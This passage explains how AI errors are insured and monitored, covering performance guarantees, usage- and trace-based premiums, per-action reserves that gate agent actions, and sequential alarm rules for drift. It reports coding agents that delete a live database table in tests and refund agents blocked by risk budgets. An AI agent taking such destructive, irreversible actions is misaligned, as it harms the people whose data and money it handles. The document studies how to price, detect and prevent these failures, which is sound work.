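Liability insurance generally responds when someone makes a legal claim against the policyholder. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024) explains why such policies often cover AI mistakes poorly. General liability policies often exclude purely financial losses. Technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies can cover them, but usually require a "failure" of the product, and a chatbot that occasionally invents an answer but otherwise works probably doesn't meet that requirement. Cyber policies typically exclude compensation that a company owes only because of a contractual promise, such as a vendor's guarantee.

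Munich Re sells the alternative, so it has a reason to stress these gaps. But on PLUS's insurance podcast *Demystifying AI Episode 2* (2024), Kenneth Carmichael of CFC, another insurer, said that its policy for technology companies covers a model that performs worse than expected, because the product has failed to do its job. He accepted that policies in other sectors may be less clear. A vendor with a policy like CFC's may want a guarantee mainly to reassure customers.

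The gap is clearer for a company that relies on its own AI. A bank that hires human valuers can recover money from their professional insurance if they negligently overvalue a house, but it has nobody to sue if its own model makes the mistake. In *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, Munich Re offers to cover such a bank for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. That test is vaguer than an error rate because somebody has to decide what a human would have done.

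A guarantee leaves a large gap in cover because it pays according to the number of errors, largely regardless of how bad the worst one is. Suppose the customer-service agent had a guaranteed harmful-error rate of no more than 0.5 per cent, and its actual rate was 0.4 per cent. The guarantee would pay nothing, even if one of those errors exposed every customer's records. Munich Re's *aiSure™* page accordingly describes the product as suited to frequent, small losses.

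### What the insurer is pricing

Suppose a vendor guarantees that its model will catch 99 per cent of fraudulent payments. The customer has 2,000 frauds a year, so the guarantee allows 20 misses, and each further miss pays $5,000. All the figures are illustrative. If misses are independent, their yearly number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard curve for counts of rare events. The expected payout is then

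$5,000 × Σ (k − 20) × P(k misses)

with the sum running over every k above 20.

| True miss rate | Expected misses | Chance of a payout | Expected excess misses | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 0.2% | 0.003 | $14 |
| 1% | 20 | 44% | 1.8 | $8,900 |
| 1.5% | 30 | 96% | 10 | $50,000 |

The insurer is mainly pricing drift and estimation error, not chance. If it knew the miss rate would stay at 0.5 per cent, the expected payout would be $14, and it could charge little more than its expenses. But it has to estimate the rate from past results. If it has only one earlier year to go on, with 10 misses in 2,000 frauds, the gamma method from the premium calculation raises the expected payout to about $330. Drift has a much larger effect, since a 10 per cent chance that the miss rate rises to 1.5 per cent for the whole year brings the expected payout to about $5,000.

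That holds only while the guaranteed detection rate is somewhat below the rate the model achieves. If the vendor guaranteed 99.5 per cent, exactly what the model achieves, chance alone would trigger a payout in about 42 per cent of years and cost $6,300 a year on average. If the vendor guaranteed 100 per cent, all 10 expected misses would count, and the expected payout would be $50,000 even without drift.

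### What Munich Re checks

Munich Re's data scientists talk to the model's developers and review how they chose and prepared the data, trained the model, and monitor and update it. They then analyse the model's past performance. *Insuring AI*, a slide presentation by Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel, lists stress tests, variation over time and variation across subsets of cases as parts of this analysis. Munich Re uses this record to estimate how likely the model is to fall short, using methods that include conformal prediction.

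Alexandra Matthews, another Munich Re underwriter, told PLUS that consistent performance matters more than how well a model performs initially. A model that always misses 3 per cent of frauds is easy to insure against missing more than 4 per cent. One that misses 0.5 per cent now and might miss 3 per cent by summer is much harder to insure at any useful threshold.

Measuring error rates on subsets of cases can reveal a weakness that the average doesn't show. A fraud model that misses one type of fraud more often than others will do worse overall if criminals switch to that type, much as the customer-service agent's error rate rose with the share of account changes.

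Munich Re had several small losses after customers' behaviour changed. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger about an insured fraud-detection model that had learned to treat short-term hotel bookings as a sign of fraud. During the Covid lockdowns, many honest customers started booking that way. The model flagged more good payments and missed more frauds, and its developers couldn't retrain it quickly enough.

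Munich Re therefore also looks at how fast a team can retrain its model, and it limits policies to one year. Quick retraining is worth more to this insurer than a slightly better model at the start. In the invented example, a rise in the miss rate to 1.5 per cent costs $50,000 if it lasts all year. If the vendor restores the original rate after three months, the expected number of misses is 15, which is under the allowance, and the expected payout is about $1,100.

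### Choosing the metric, threshold and payout

A badly chosen metric can make a guarantee worthless. A vendor could catch every fraud by flagging every payment, so a guarantee about detection also needs a limit on false alarms. The solar-panel vendor promised to find 100 per cent of faults with no false alarms. Bärnreuther said plentiful data made that ambitious guarantee easy to price.

The payout can be a fixed amount or the customer's actual loss. TWAICE, a German company, estimates the health of electric-vehicle batteries from their data, without a physical test. According to TWAICE's *Guaranteed performance or your money back*, a customer receives eight times what it paid TWAICE if the estimate is off by more than 2 per cent. (Carrier Management reports eight times the price of the battery, but TWAICE specifies the price of the analytics.) A fixed multiple is quick to calculate but may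 differ greatly from the cost of replacing a good battery too early. Barker, which values luxury goods used as collateral for loans, instead pays the difference when its valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers that promise.

Deciding what caused a loss can be harder than measuring it. MKIII sells a model that screens borrowers for US credit unions and community banks. Lucas reports in *AI makes mistakes?* that MKIII's insurance pays if "excess errors" by the model cause borrowers to default more often than it predicted, but doesn't cover defaults caused by interest rates or a weak economy. But Munich Re says its cover for MKIII includes shifts in borrower behaviour, which a weak economy causes too. In a recession, the insurer and the lender could easily disagree about which defaults are covered, which would remove much of the simplicity that makes a guarantee attractive.

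Lenders using MKIII have collectively paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover. The company's co-founder said the main benefit was being able to hold less capital against the loans, so the guarantee can be valuable to lenders even if it never pays out.

In February 2026, the insurer Mosaic began selling cover developed with Munich Re to AI vendors worldwide. Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026) gives the initial capacity as up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic calls the structure "parametric-like", meaning that payment depends on measured performance instead of a long investigation. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram, who heads AI underwriting at Mosaic, gave examples of possible thresholds: detecting 95 per cent of defects or 98 per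 cent of frauds, or valuing a property within 10 per cent of its sale price. Each policy sets its own threshold, and applicants must supply past predictions and the actual outcomes. Vendors with new products probably need a guarantee most, but they may not have that record yet.

### Why generative AI is harder to guarantee

Generated text has no natural check like the cardholder's complaint that usually reveals a missed fraud, or the sale that eventually gives a house a definite price. Munich Re points out that a generative task usually has no single correct output, that people may disagree about quality, and that they may not recognise an invented fact until later. Good results on one task are also weak evidence of good results on another, and the developer may change the foundation model during the policy period.

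Munich Re's answer is to limit the guarantee, like the test, to one specified task, restrict what users can ask, and agree in advance on what counts as an error. For the customer-service agent, the guarantee might cover only refund requests on orders from the past year, and define an error as a refund that the company's written policy does not allow. Reviewers could then check each decision against the policy. But this guarantee would not cover disclosures of customer data, which accounted for most of the expected loss in the premium example.

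If reviewers can read only a sample of conversations to find errors, chance can seriously affect whether the guarantee pays out. Suppose the guarantee allows harmful errors in 0.5 per cent of all conversations and reviewers read 3,000, so that the 16th error triggers a payout. An agent with a true error rate of 0.4 per cent, which is within the limit, would still trigger a payout 16 per cent of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.6 per cent would avoid one 29 per cent of the time. A larger sample would make both mistakes less likely but would require more reviewing.

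For hallucinations and harmful content, Munich Re pays only if the customer suffers actual damage, such as a legal liability, in addition to a breach of the threshold. This is stricter for the customer than a guarantee that pays a fixed sum for each error. For copyright and privacy, where the law is less settled, Munich Re hopes to move eventually from performance-based cover to full liability insurance.

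### Armilla's warranty and liability cover

Armilla, a start-up that assesses AI systems and arranges cover with larger insurers, first offered something like a refund. The sample terms in its *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024) cover the buyer of an AI model for one year if the model misses the performance and fairness targets in an assessment. There is no deductible, but the buyer must first notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem. The limit is the annual cost of the model, much like the cap in OpenAI's standard terms.

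In April 2025, Armilla (2025) launched a liability policy that kept part of this approach. It covers legal costs and damages when an AI system underperforms and somebody sues. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times article, explains that a single mistake would not trigger the policy, but a fall from 95 to 85 per cent correct answers could. Armilla said the policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected. A company could therefore lose a lawsuit over a chatbot's mistake and recover nothing if the chatbot was making mistakes at its usual rate.

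The version that Armilla (2026) announced in January looks broader. It covers financial losses to others from "hallucination, inaccuracies, drift, or measurable underperformance". If the policy wording follows that list, one hallucination might now be enough to support a claim. The announcement also lists data leaks, property damage and failures by AI agents. Armilla still sells its warranty. Its *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* now presents the warranty as a way for vendors to back promises in their contracts.

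### Will guarantees become a smaller part of the market?

Armilla's move from warranties to liability cover suggests that insurers will expand beyond performance guarantees. Chaucer, the lead insurer on Armilla's liability policy, says the policy builds on the earlier warranty and cites growing demand for broader liability protection. Matthews told PLUS that Munich Re also added cover for companies that use AI, including for harm to their customers, as ordinary businesses adopted the technology. Liability cover can suit more companies because any company that uses AI can be sued, while a guarantee requires a measurable result and a record of past performance. A vendor may also stop buying guarantees once its own reputation is strong enough that it no longer needs Munich Re's.

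Guarantees are still attracting new sellers, such as Mosaic, and in October 2025 Bärnreuther said that vendors were bringing Munich Re more business than corporate users were. It therefore seems most likely that sales of guarantees will keep growing while their share of the market falls. Bärnreuther also thinks insurers may include AI cover in ordinary policies if losses stay small. That would threaten separate AI liability policies more than guarantees, because many ordinary policies would still not cover a vendor's contractual promise.

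## What can usage data and agent logs add to the price?

The $308,000 premium for the customer-service agent was based on an assumed million conversations a year, but most insurers would use the company's revenue or size instead. Trout and colleagues point out that a firm that occasionally summarises documents with AI can then look the same as one that runs many customer-service agents.

Suppose another retailer has the same revenue and the same agent, but only 50,000 conversations a year. A premium proportional to its usage would be about $15,400. An insurer that looked only at revenue might charge both companies the average, about $162,000. The lighter user would probably decline. The heavier user would accept, and its expected claims of $200,000 would exceed its premium. Headcount can even fall as AI exposure rises, for example when a company replaces half its support staff with an agent.

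### What the data would show

An insurer that prices by usage needs to choose the right unit. Model providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word, but a long chat about a lost parcel uses more tokens than a short one that ends in a $150 refund. The number and value of refunds would track losses more closely than tokens do. The table adapts a list of useful telemetry from Trout and colleagues to the customer-service agent.

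| Data | What the underwriter could learn |
|---|---|
| Conversations per month | Exposure |
| Model version | Whether the company still uses the model that the testers assessed |
| Filter settings and blocked requests | Whether the reply filter is on, and how often it steps in |
| Tool calls | How many refunds the agent issues, how large they are, and which records it opens |
| Human approvals | Whether large refunds really go to staff |
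| Topics of replies, in aggregate | Whether the agent has moved from basic support into, say, financial advice |

Most of the usage data and logs help the insurer judge whether the 0.4 per cent error rate from the test still applies, but some are ambiguous. For example, a rise in blocked requests could mean more attacks or a stricter filter, so the insurer would have to ask which.

### Who holds the data, and why they may not share it

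Model providers and cloud companies already hold much of this information. Trout and colleagues expect that, after an early period of frequent audits, insurers will eventually get it from these companies, as some cyber insurers do from cloud companies. But to connect actions to losses, an insurer also needs the retailer's data. The model provider sees only that the agent requested a $150 refund, while the retailer's payment system records whether the refund went out and its complaints file shows whether anyone complained.

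Logs from different companies are hard to compare. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* finds no published standard for stating what an agent may do, and each governance tool on the market uses its own format. Even the teams that run agents do not always know everything their agents can access.

Customers have good reasons to refuse to share logs. Traces contain the messages, addresses and order histories of people who never agreed to share them with an insurer. Prompts and tool calls reveal how a company built its product, and the insurer may also cover its competitors. Logs can also hurt the policyholder after a loss, since Trout and colleagues want claims staff to use them to check whether the company did what it said it would do.

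Sharing less data would meet some of these objections. Most rows in the table need only counts and settings, and Trout and colleagues suggest anonymised totals for the content of replies. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) separates the full operational log, which the company can redact, from a permanent audit record and from the data used for pricing. The audit record holds hashes, which are short codes computed from the original entries. After a loss, the company could release the relevant log and the insurer could check it against the hashes. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea in payments, where the merchant and the payment network each see only the fields they need.

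Trout and colleagues hope automatic telemetry will take as little effort as the devices car insurers use to record driving, and be cheap enough to make small policies worthwhile. But early audits will be labour-intensive, and a 10 per cent discount would save the lighter retailer $1,540 a year, which would not pay for much work on its logs.

### Lemonade's price for self-driven miles

In January 2026 the US insurer Lemonade (2026) launched a car insurance policy that cuts the per-mile rate by about 50 per cent while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software is engaged. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so a person still sits at the wheel. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla’s Data* (2026), Tesla supplies vehicle data that Lemonade's models use to distinguish human from autonomous driving.

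The discount applies to only part of the bill. A pay-per-mile customer pays a monthly base rate plus a few cents per mile, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*. At a hypothetical base rate of $50 and 6 cents per mile, someone who drives 1,000 miles a month would pay $110. If FSD drove 700 of those miles at half the per-mile rate, the bill would be $89, a saving of 19 per cent.

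Lemonade began in Arizona and planned to add Oregon in February, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). It added Colorado in June (Recamara, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*, 2026). In October, Lemonade (2026) extended the cover to Teslas with older hardware that run a lighter version of FSD. It expects future software updates to justify further price cuts, so the software version may eventually affect the price as much as the driver's record does.

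Lemonade says its data show "significantly reduced risk" when FSD is engaged, but its 50 per cent discount does not prove that FSD halves claims. Drivers probably use the software more on easy roads, where they would have crashed less anyway. If a driver takes control two seconds before a collision, someone must decide whether the crash counts against the human miles or the FSD miles. Tesla, which supplies the data, also sells the software that the discount promotes.

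Other insurers want more evidence. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before insurers set different rates for automated miles. Repair costs matter because fewer crashes might not reduce the total paid in claims if each crash damages expensive sensors.

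The approach is spreading, and PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) describes other usage-based cover. An insurer could price the customer-service agent similarly, charging 31 cents per conversation and less for conversations that staff review.

### Pricing from the full record of a task

Lemonade needs to know only whether FSD was on for each mile. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu and colleagues propose using the whole trace of an agent's work, a method they call trace-economic underwriting.

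One approach is to price each combination of one customer, one task and one trace. The customer matters because a command that is harmless on an analyst's test data can be ruinous at a payments company. Across the approach's four customer profiles, average exposed assets range from $2,000 for a read-only user to $250,000 for a financial operations team.

Software sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as read, write, message or delete, and gives it five scores:

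- **Irreversibility:** how hard the action is to undo, from 0 for a read to 1 for a permanent deletion.
- **Blast radius:** how many files, records or outside parties it affects.
- **Uncertainty:** how unsure the agent was about it.
- **Timing:** when it happened in the task.
- **Attribution:** how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss.

Fixed rules set the scores, so the insurer and the customer can both check them. The scores combine as follows:

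action risk = irreversibility × (weighted sum of the other four scores)

Multiplying by irreversibility means that a read always scores zero.

### One database deletion, step by step

Xu and colleagues work through a case in which a coding agent repairs some date-handling code and then runs a migration that overwrites live database records. Suppose the agent permanently deletes the records instead, and all the other scores stay the same. The trace has ten actions. Eight of them, mostly reads, score zero, and the code edit scores 0.081. For the deletion, with the weights for coding tasks:

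action risk = 1.00 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.69

The trace's risk is 60 per cent of the average action risk plus 40 per cent of the worst, so that harmless reads cannot hide one dangerous command:

trace risk = 0.6 × 0.077 + 0.4 × 0.69 ≈ 0.32

An S-shaped curve turns this into the chance of a claim:

chance of a claim = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6 × trace risk)) ≈ 26 per cent

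The insurer then works out what it would pay on the loss, which is $29,200 in the case study. For a software company with $35,000 of exposed assets, the paper's default terms are a $1,750 deductible and a $28,000 limit. Subtracting the deductible leaves $27,450, which is within the limit. The method also reduces the payment if the logs do not clearly tie the loss to the agent. With an attribution factor of 0.9, the payment is about $24,700 and the expected claim is about $6,300.

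premium = 1.05 × expected claim + 0.3 × CVaR + $50

With a 26 per cent chance of a claim, every outcome in the worst 5 per cent involves a claim, so CVaR here is $24,700. The premium is therefore about $14,100.

Nobody would pay $14,100 to insure one task, so the score is better used to stop the deletion. The software can calculate the score before the command runs. Xu and colleagues would intervene whenever the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of intervening, which they put at $80 for an engineer's review. In the case study, an alert also requires a chance of a claim above 15 per cent and an irreversibility score above 0.5, and the deletion meets both conditions. Completed traces would help set the rates for later work.

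Small choices change these results considerably. Xu and colleagues define the worst actions as the top 20 per cent, which is two out of ten, but their case study uses only the worst one. Averaging the worst two would lower the estimated chance of a claim to 14 per cent, just below the alert threshold. Their $12,324 premium for the original migration also looks too low by their own formula. The premium is based on a CVaR of about $18,300, but a 22 per cent chance of losing $29,200 would make CVaR $29,200 before any deductible.

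### The test on simulated customers

Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 tasks across four customer profiles and four types of work. For each task, the simulator drew a hidden probability of failure and generated action scores from it, with some random noise. It set the correct price at the hidden probability multiplied by the average loss for that type of work. The pricing errors mentioned earlier, $17,700 for a single price and $569 for prices based on traces, are average distances from this correct price.

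That comparison is weak evidence about real customers, because the target and the price depend on shared inputs. The simulator built the action scores from the hidden probability, so the estimated and true probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.95. The target and the price also used the same assumed loss sizes. The experiment shows that the method can recover information that the simulator put into the traces.

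Much of the improvement may not require traces. With a single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. These gaps almost exactly match the differences between the paper's average expected loss for each type of work and its overall average of $19,900. The averages were $75,200 for financial work, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work, and $300 for documents. An insurer could remove these subsidies by charging a separate price for each type of work.

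### The test on real coding traces

Xu and colleagues also took 1,000 traces of real coding agents from a public collection called SWE-smith. They used rules to assign a customer profile and a dollar loss to each trace, then calculated how different policies would have changed the losses. The table's CVaR for pricing alone is calculated from the reported 72 per cent reduction.

| Policy | Tasks interrupted | CVaR |
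|---|---|---|
| Pricing alone | None | about $11,000 |
| Stop every deletion, database action and financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Stop when the trace suggests that review is worth its cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| Follow the advice of a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | about $3,100 |

Pricing alone left CVaR unchanged because a premium pays for a loss without preventing it. The simple rule that stops three kinds of action achieved about three-quarters of the reduction in CVaR that scoring the traces did. Scoring also interrupted fewer tasks, which would matter to a company that bought an agent to save staff time. But nobody stopped a live agent in this experiment, and the benefit of each interruption was an assumption.

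The real traces also gave a much weaker signal than the simulated ones. On 5,000 SWE-smith traces, Xu and colleagues checked how often their model ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one. It did so 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 68 per cent for a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls. The trace risk alone, which is the number the premium formula uses, was right only 55 per cent of the time. An insurer should therefore expect pricing errors far above $569, and failing a coding task is only a rough proxy for causing a claim.

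Xu and colleagues built the dollar figures from scenarios rather than insurance claims, and used 31 public incidents to check their scale. Expert reviewers left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but they started from suggested answers. They fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in 54 per cent of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the review supports the labelling rules but does not confirm the size of the losses.

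The method works only for an agent with a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces. Xu and colleagues show that the number of past tasks an insurer needs grows with the number of features in the trace. An agent that can use any tool for any purpose has no natural limit on the number of features, so its past tasks may be of little use in predicting its next one.

The customer-service agent fits the requirement because it has order search and refund tools, but the scoring rules suit it poorly. Xu and colleagues found that in customer-service tasks, a trace with few actions can be a sign of failure because company policy stopped the agent from helping. The curve that turns trace risk into a claim probability may therefore need to slope the other way. The rules also score an action mainly by its type, so a message containing another customer's address would probably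 score much like one containing a delivery date. Yet disclosures account for most of the expected loss in the premium example.

### Pricing each action or each job

In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes replacing annual liability cover with a price on each action that changes something outside the agent. For example, an agent that handles refunds never holds the password to the refund tool. It proposes a refund, and separate software sorts the proposal into one of seven classes and calculates a reserve, a cautious estimate of the extra loss compared with a safe alternative. If the reserve fits within a fixed budget, the software deducts it and the refund goes ahead. Otherwise the software takes the safe alternative, such as drafting the refund for a person to approve.

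In one of Chen's tests, the software blocked a $500 refund because the refund needed a reserve of 675 and the budget was 500. It allowed ten $50 coupons because each was small enough to need no reserve. Chen fixed this by adding up payments to the same customer over a period. An insurer that charges little or nothing for small refunds would need the same rule.

The budget needed to release half of an agent's weighted actions varied 22-fold, from 289 units for simulated refunds to 6,457 for database work. In a live test with three models and two database tasks, a budget of 500 prevented the loss in all 30 runs, which was almost guaranteed because deleting a table needed a reserve of about 6,400. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs, and the third did so in two. The trials were small, and the reserves are a way to ration risky actions rather than premiums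 checked against claims.

Hua and colleagues price a whole job instead. A neutral account holds the agent's fee until the work passes a check. If the agent must handle the customer's money, an underwriter can also quote a premium and require the agent's provider to put up collateral. In their example, a customer who wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars pays a premium of 20 cents, and the provider deposits $1. The premium formula is

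premium = chance of failure × (amount at risk − collateral) × (1 + loading)

They simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 per cent. Even with perfect knowledge of each job's risk, an underwriter that charged no loading lost money. A 10 per cent loading made it profitable, but raising the loading from zero to 100 per cent cut the share of customers who bought cover from 45 to 13 per cent. When the underwriter underestimated risk by missing every sign of failure, its loss grew from about 1,400 to 67,500 units, while more customers bought the underpriced cover.

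In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, a premium of this type covered claims and administrative costs in at most 4.5 per cent of periods. Their own formula, which charges for CVaR, covered them in 24 per cent of periods at the 0.3 rate used for the deletion and in 80 per cent at a rate of 1.0, but fewer customers bought cover at the higher price. Hua and colleagues leave the choice of pricing model to the underwriter and say the bottleneck is estimating risk. Recording every action does not remove that bottleneck until insurers can also record which actions led to claims.

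## How does an insurer notice that a deployed system has got worse?

Suppose the customer-service agent begins the policy year at the 0.4 per cent error rate its insurer used to set the premium, and the rate doubles some months later. The cause might be a faulty link to the order database, or an instruction somebody edited without telling the insurer. At 0.8 per cent, the agent makes about 77 extra harmful errors a week. In the premium example, a harmful error costs $50 on average, so a full year at the higher rate would add $200,000 of claims. All figures for the agent are illustrative.

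A monitoring process that could catch the change has six steps:

1. Software picks 500 of the week's roughly 19,000 conversations at random.
2. A model grades them by the same definition of a harmful error as in the original test, and people check some of its grades.
3. The company compares the count with the tested rate, which predicts 2 errors in 500 conversations.
4. A rule that both parties agreed in advance decides whether the difference is large enough to raise an alarm.
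5. Staff check whether the errors are real, whether customers' questions have changed, and what anyone altered recently.
6. The company fixes the fault, or restricts the agent until it can.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. It found that existing approaches largely automate observing a system, detecting problems and reporting them, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating problems and responding to them. An insurer that asks only whether a company has monitoring software therefore learns little about what happens after an alarm.

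### Signals of harm and indirect signals

Graded errors are one of several signals that an insurer could ask for.

| Signal | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Graded errors | Harmful errors in a sample | Covers few conversations |
| Complaints | Errors that customers notice and report | Many customers never complain |
| Reversals | Refunds and account changes that staff later undo | Staff have to find the error first |
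| Near misses | Bad refunds that a reviewer stops in time | Fall when reviewers pay less attention |
| Changed inputs | New topics or kinds of customer | Often harmless |
| Blocked requests | Messages that the filter stops | Also rise when the filter gets stricter |
| Human overrides | Agent decisions that staff change | Also rise when staff get stricter |

Graded errors, complaints, reversals and near misses record actual mistakes. Changed inputs, blocked requests and overrides are only signs that mistakes may have become more common, but they are available the same day. These signs are most useful for deciding which conversations to grade next.

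Complaints can reveal a problem that formal tests miss. In March and April 2026, three changes made Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, worse. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and one added an instruction to write less. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Neither staff use nor the company's evaluations initially reproduced the problems. The lower reasoning setting lasted 34 days, and the bug lasted 15.

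Much the same had happened in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began reporting worse answers early that month, but the company did not open an investigation until late in the month. Willison (2025) highlights the company's admission that its evaluations did not capture the decline and that its privacy practices made the cause harder to find. If a large AI developer can miss a decline for weeks, a retailer that only reruns its original 3,000 test conversations could too. Grading live conversations is safer, and complaints are more informative if the retailer sorts them by software version and type of request.

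### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The simplest alarm rule is an ordinary significance test. If the agent's true error rate is still 0.4 per cent, the chance of 5 or more errors in a week's 500 conversations is about 5 per cent, so the company might treat 5 or more errors as an alarm. That would be reasonable for a single check, but over 52 weekly checks an unchanged agent has a 94 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm, and would set off almost three on average.

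Testing the running total instead of each week's count doesn't solve the problem, because every new check is another opportunity for random variation to push the total over the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated data whose true average never changed. They set an ordinary test to be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Its error rate stayed within that limit when they checked once, but soon exceeded it when they checked after each new observation.

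The company could require 7 errors in a week before raising an alarm. An unchanged agent would then cause a false alarm about once every four years, but if the agent's error rate doubled, the rule would take nine weeks on average to detect it. The rule is slow because it uses only one week's count at a time, so three weeks in a row with 6 errors each would not trigger it.

### The cumulative likelihood-ratio rule

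Sequential tests allow for repeated checking and carry evidence forward from one check to the next. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend one for monitoring deaths after surgery. Applied to the agent, it keeps a running score S and updates it after each graded conversation:

S = max(0, previous S + m)

m = log(R / (1 − p + Rp)) if the conversation contains a harmful error

m = log(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) if it does not

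Here p is the expected chance of an error, and the monitor is designed to detect an R-fold increase in the odds of one. R is often set to 2, which is almost the same as a doubling of the error rate when errors are rare. With p = 0.004 and R = 2, each harmful error adds 0.689 to the score and each harmless conversation subtracts 0.004, so it takes about 173 harmless conversations to cancel one error.

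The score measures how much better a doubled rate fits the recent results than the tested rate does. An alarm set at odds of 100 to 1 goes off when the score reaches a limit of log 100, or about 4.6. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care in England and Wales, used the same limit to look for a doubling in the odds of death.

Because the score can't fall below zero, a long good record can't offset a later decline. Steiner and Woodall compare their rule with a popular chart that has no such floor. In simulations where six patients in a row died after 93 ordinary cases, their rule always raised an alarm, while the other chart did so 32 per cent of the time.

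The floor also makes the score restart many times, so even an unchanged agent will eventually set off an alarm, about once every four years with these settings. An insurer with 100 similar customers can expect about 25 false alarms a year.

Some evidence suggests that the approach works on real records. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a related test to 23,020 heart operations in Massachusetts, looking for hospitals where the odds of death had at least doubled. The test raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had identified five cases at two. But the study was retrospective, and a death is much easier to recognise than a harmful chatbot reply.

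### How long detection takes

At the doubled rate, an average week contains 4 harmful errors and 496 harmless conversations, which together add about 0.78 to the score, so the score takes about six weeks to reach 4.6. By then the agent has made roughly 460 extra errors, at an expected cost of $23,000, compared with $200,000 for a full year at the higher rate.

Grading more conversations shortens the delay. The table keeps the alarm limit the same and assumes that grading costs $1 per conversation.

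| Conversations graded a week | Average delay | Extra errors | Time between false alarms | Yearly grading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12 weeks | 920 | 8 years | $13,000 |
| 500 | 6 weeks | 460 | 4 years | $26,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 weeks | 230 | 2 years | $52,000 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 weeks | 115 | 1 year | $104,000 |

Grading 1,000 conversations a week instead of 500 costs another $26,000 a year. Each time the error rate doubles, the larger sample prevents 230 errors, worth $11,500. The extra grading pays for itself only if the rate doubles more than twice a year, or if grading costs much less than $1 per conversation.

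The company could also grade more account changes, which produced all three disclosures of customer data in the test. A random sample of 500 conversations includes only 25 account changes, so a separate score for them would take about 25 weeks to detect a doubling in their error rate. Grading 250 account changes and 250 other conversations would cut that delay to two and a half weeks but raise the delay for everything else from 8 weeks to 15. The insurer would probably accept slower detection elsewhere because disclosures cause most of the expected loss.

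A model can also stretch a small amount of human grading. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a model grade many answers, then correct its bias with the few that people have graded:

estimated error rate = model's rate on the ungraded answers + (people's rate − model's rate on the answers that people graded)

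One test of the method used a small language model that answered exam-style questions. Each step supplied one answer graded by people and 15 without human grades, and the questions became harder after step 200. The average error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. Monitoring with human grades alone raised an alarm at about step 530. Adding a model's grades brought the alarm forward to about step 500, or about step 450 with a stronger model as grader. The improvement is modest, and the default settings allowed up to a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, but model grading is cheap enough that even slightly earlier detection could be worthwhile.

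The size of the change matters more than any of these refinements. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows, for a different sequential method, that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in errors is larger. With the agent's rule, a fourfold rise would take less than two weeks to detect. The rule's main weakness is that it can miss small rises. If the error rate settled at 0.55 per cent, the score would fall in an average week, because 0.55 is closer to 0.4 than to 0.8. The insurer could pay $75,000 a year in extra claims for a long time without an alarm. A second score with R = 1.5 would help, but it would still take about five months to detect a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent.

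### Harmless and harmful drift

Inputs change constantly, and a monitor that reacted to every change would waste a lot of staff time. *Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025) offers a way to decide which changes matter. Its method was designed for the models insurers use to price their own policies, such as a model that predicts motor claims, rather than for insured AI systems.

They distinguish virtual drift (covariate shift) from real concept drift, which here means a change in the risk itself. To detect real drift, they first test whether the model still ranks customers correctly from low to high risk. They then test whether its predicted claim rates are right, overall and within groups of similarly priced customers. If the ranking has deteriorated, or the predicted rates are wrong for particular groups, the insurer should rebuild the model. If only the overall rate is wrong,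 it can keep the model and adjust all the prices.

Brauer and colleagues tried this on a French motor portfolio with simulated claims. When they raised every driver's claim frequency by 10 per cent, the ranking test detected nothing and the test of the overall level correctly detected the shift. When they raised frequency progressively with age, the ranking test detected the two larger changes at the usual 5 per cent significance level but not the smallest.

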